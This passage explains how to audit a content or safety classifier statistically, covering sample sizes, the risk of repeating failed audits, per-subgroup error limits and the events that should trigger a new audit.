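The sample must also be large enough that a good classifier is likely to pass. If only 20 low-scoring exchanges were true cases, well within the limit of 100, a sample of 29,250 would still have a 45% chance of including at least one, and the classifier would then fail. Reviewing about 46,000 exchanges and allowing one true case would protect equally well against a bad classifier, and the good one would pass 75% of the time.

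Repeating a failed audit until it passes makes an unacceptable classifier more likely to be accepted. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) criticises this practice in legal document review, where teams resume work after a failed sample and test again until a sample contains no relevant documents. If an unacceptable classifier has a 5% chance of passing each audit, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. To allow two attempts, an operator can limit the chance of passing an unacceptable classifier to 2.5% per attempt, which raises the number of low-scoring reviews from 29,250 to about 36,000 per attempt.

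Each subgroup needs its own sample and its own upper limit on the error rate. The 300 reviewed flags might include only a few from chemistry students, whose false positive rate could be many times the average. To show with 95% confidence that misses make up no more than 0.3% of unflagged exchanges in each of five languages, reviewers would have to read 1,000 unflagged exchanges from each language and find no true cases. With five such limits, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 23%, so the operator should either use a higher confidence level for each limit or name the most important subgroups in advance.

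The rule should also list the events that require a new audit, such as a new threshold, a retrained classifier, a revised definition or a change of the monitored model. A drift alarm can trigger one too. Pinterest's system alerts staff when the weekly estimate moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect. They then rerun the labelling on the same items and send the most influential positives to experts, so that they don't mistake a labelling error for a real change.
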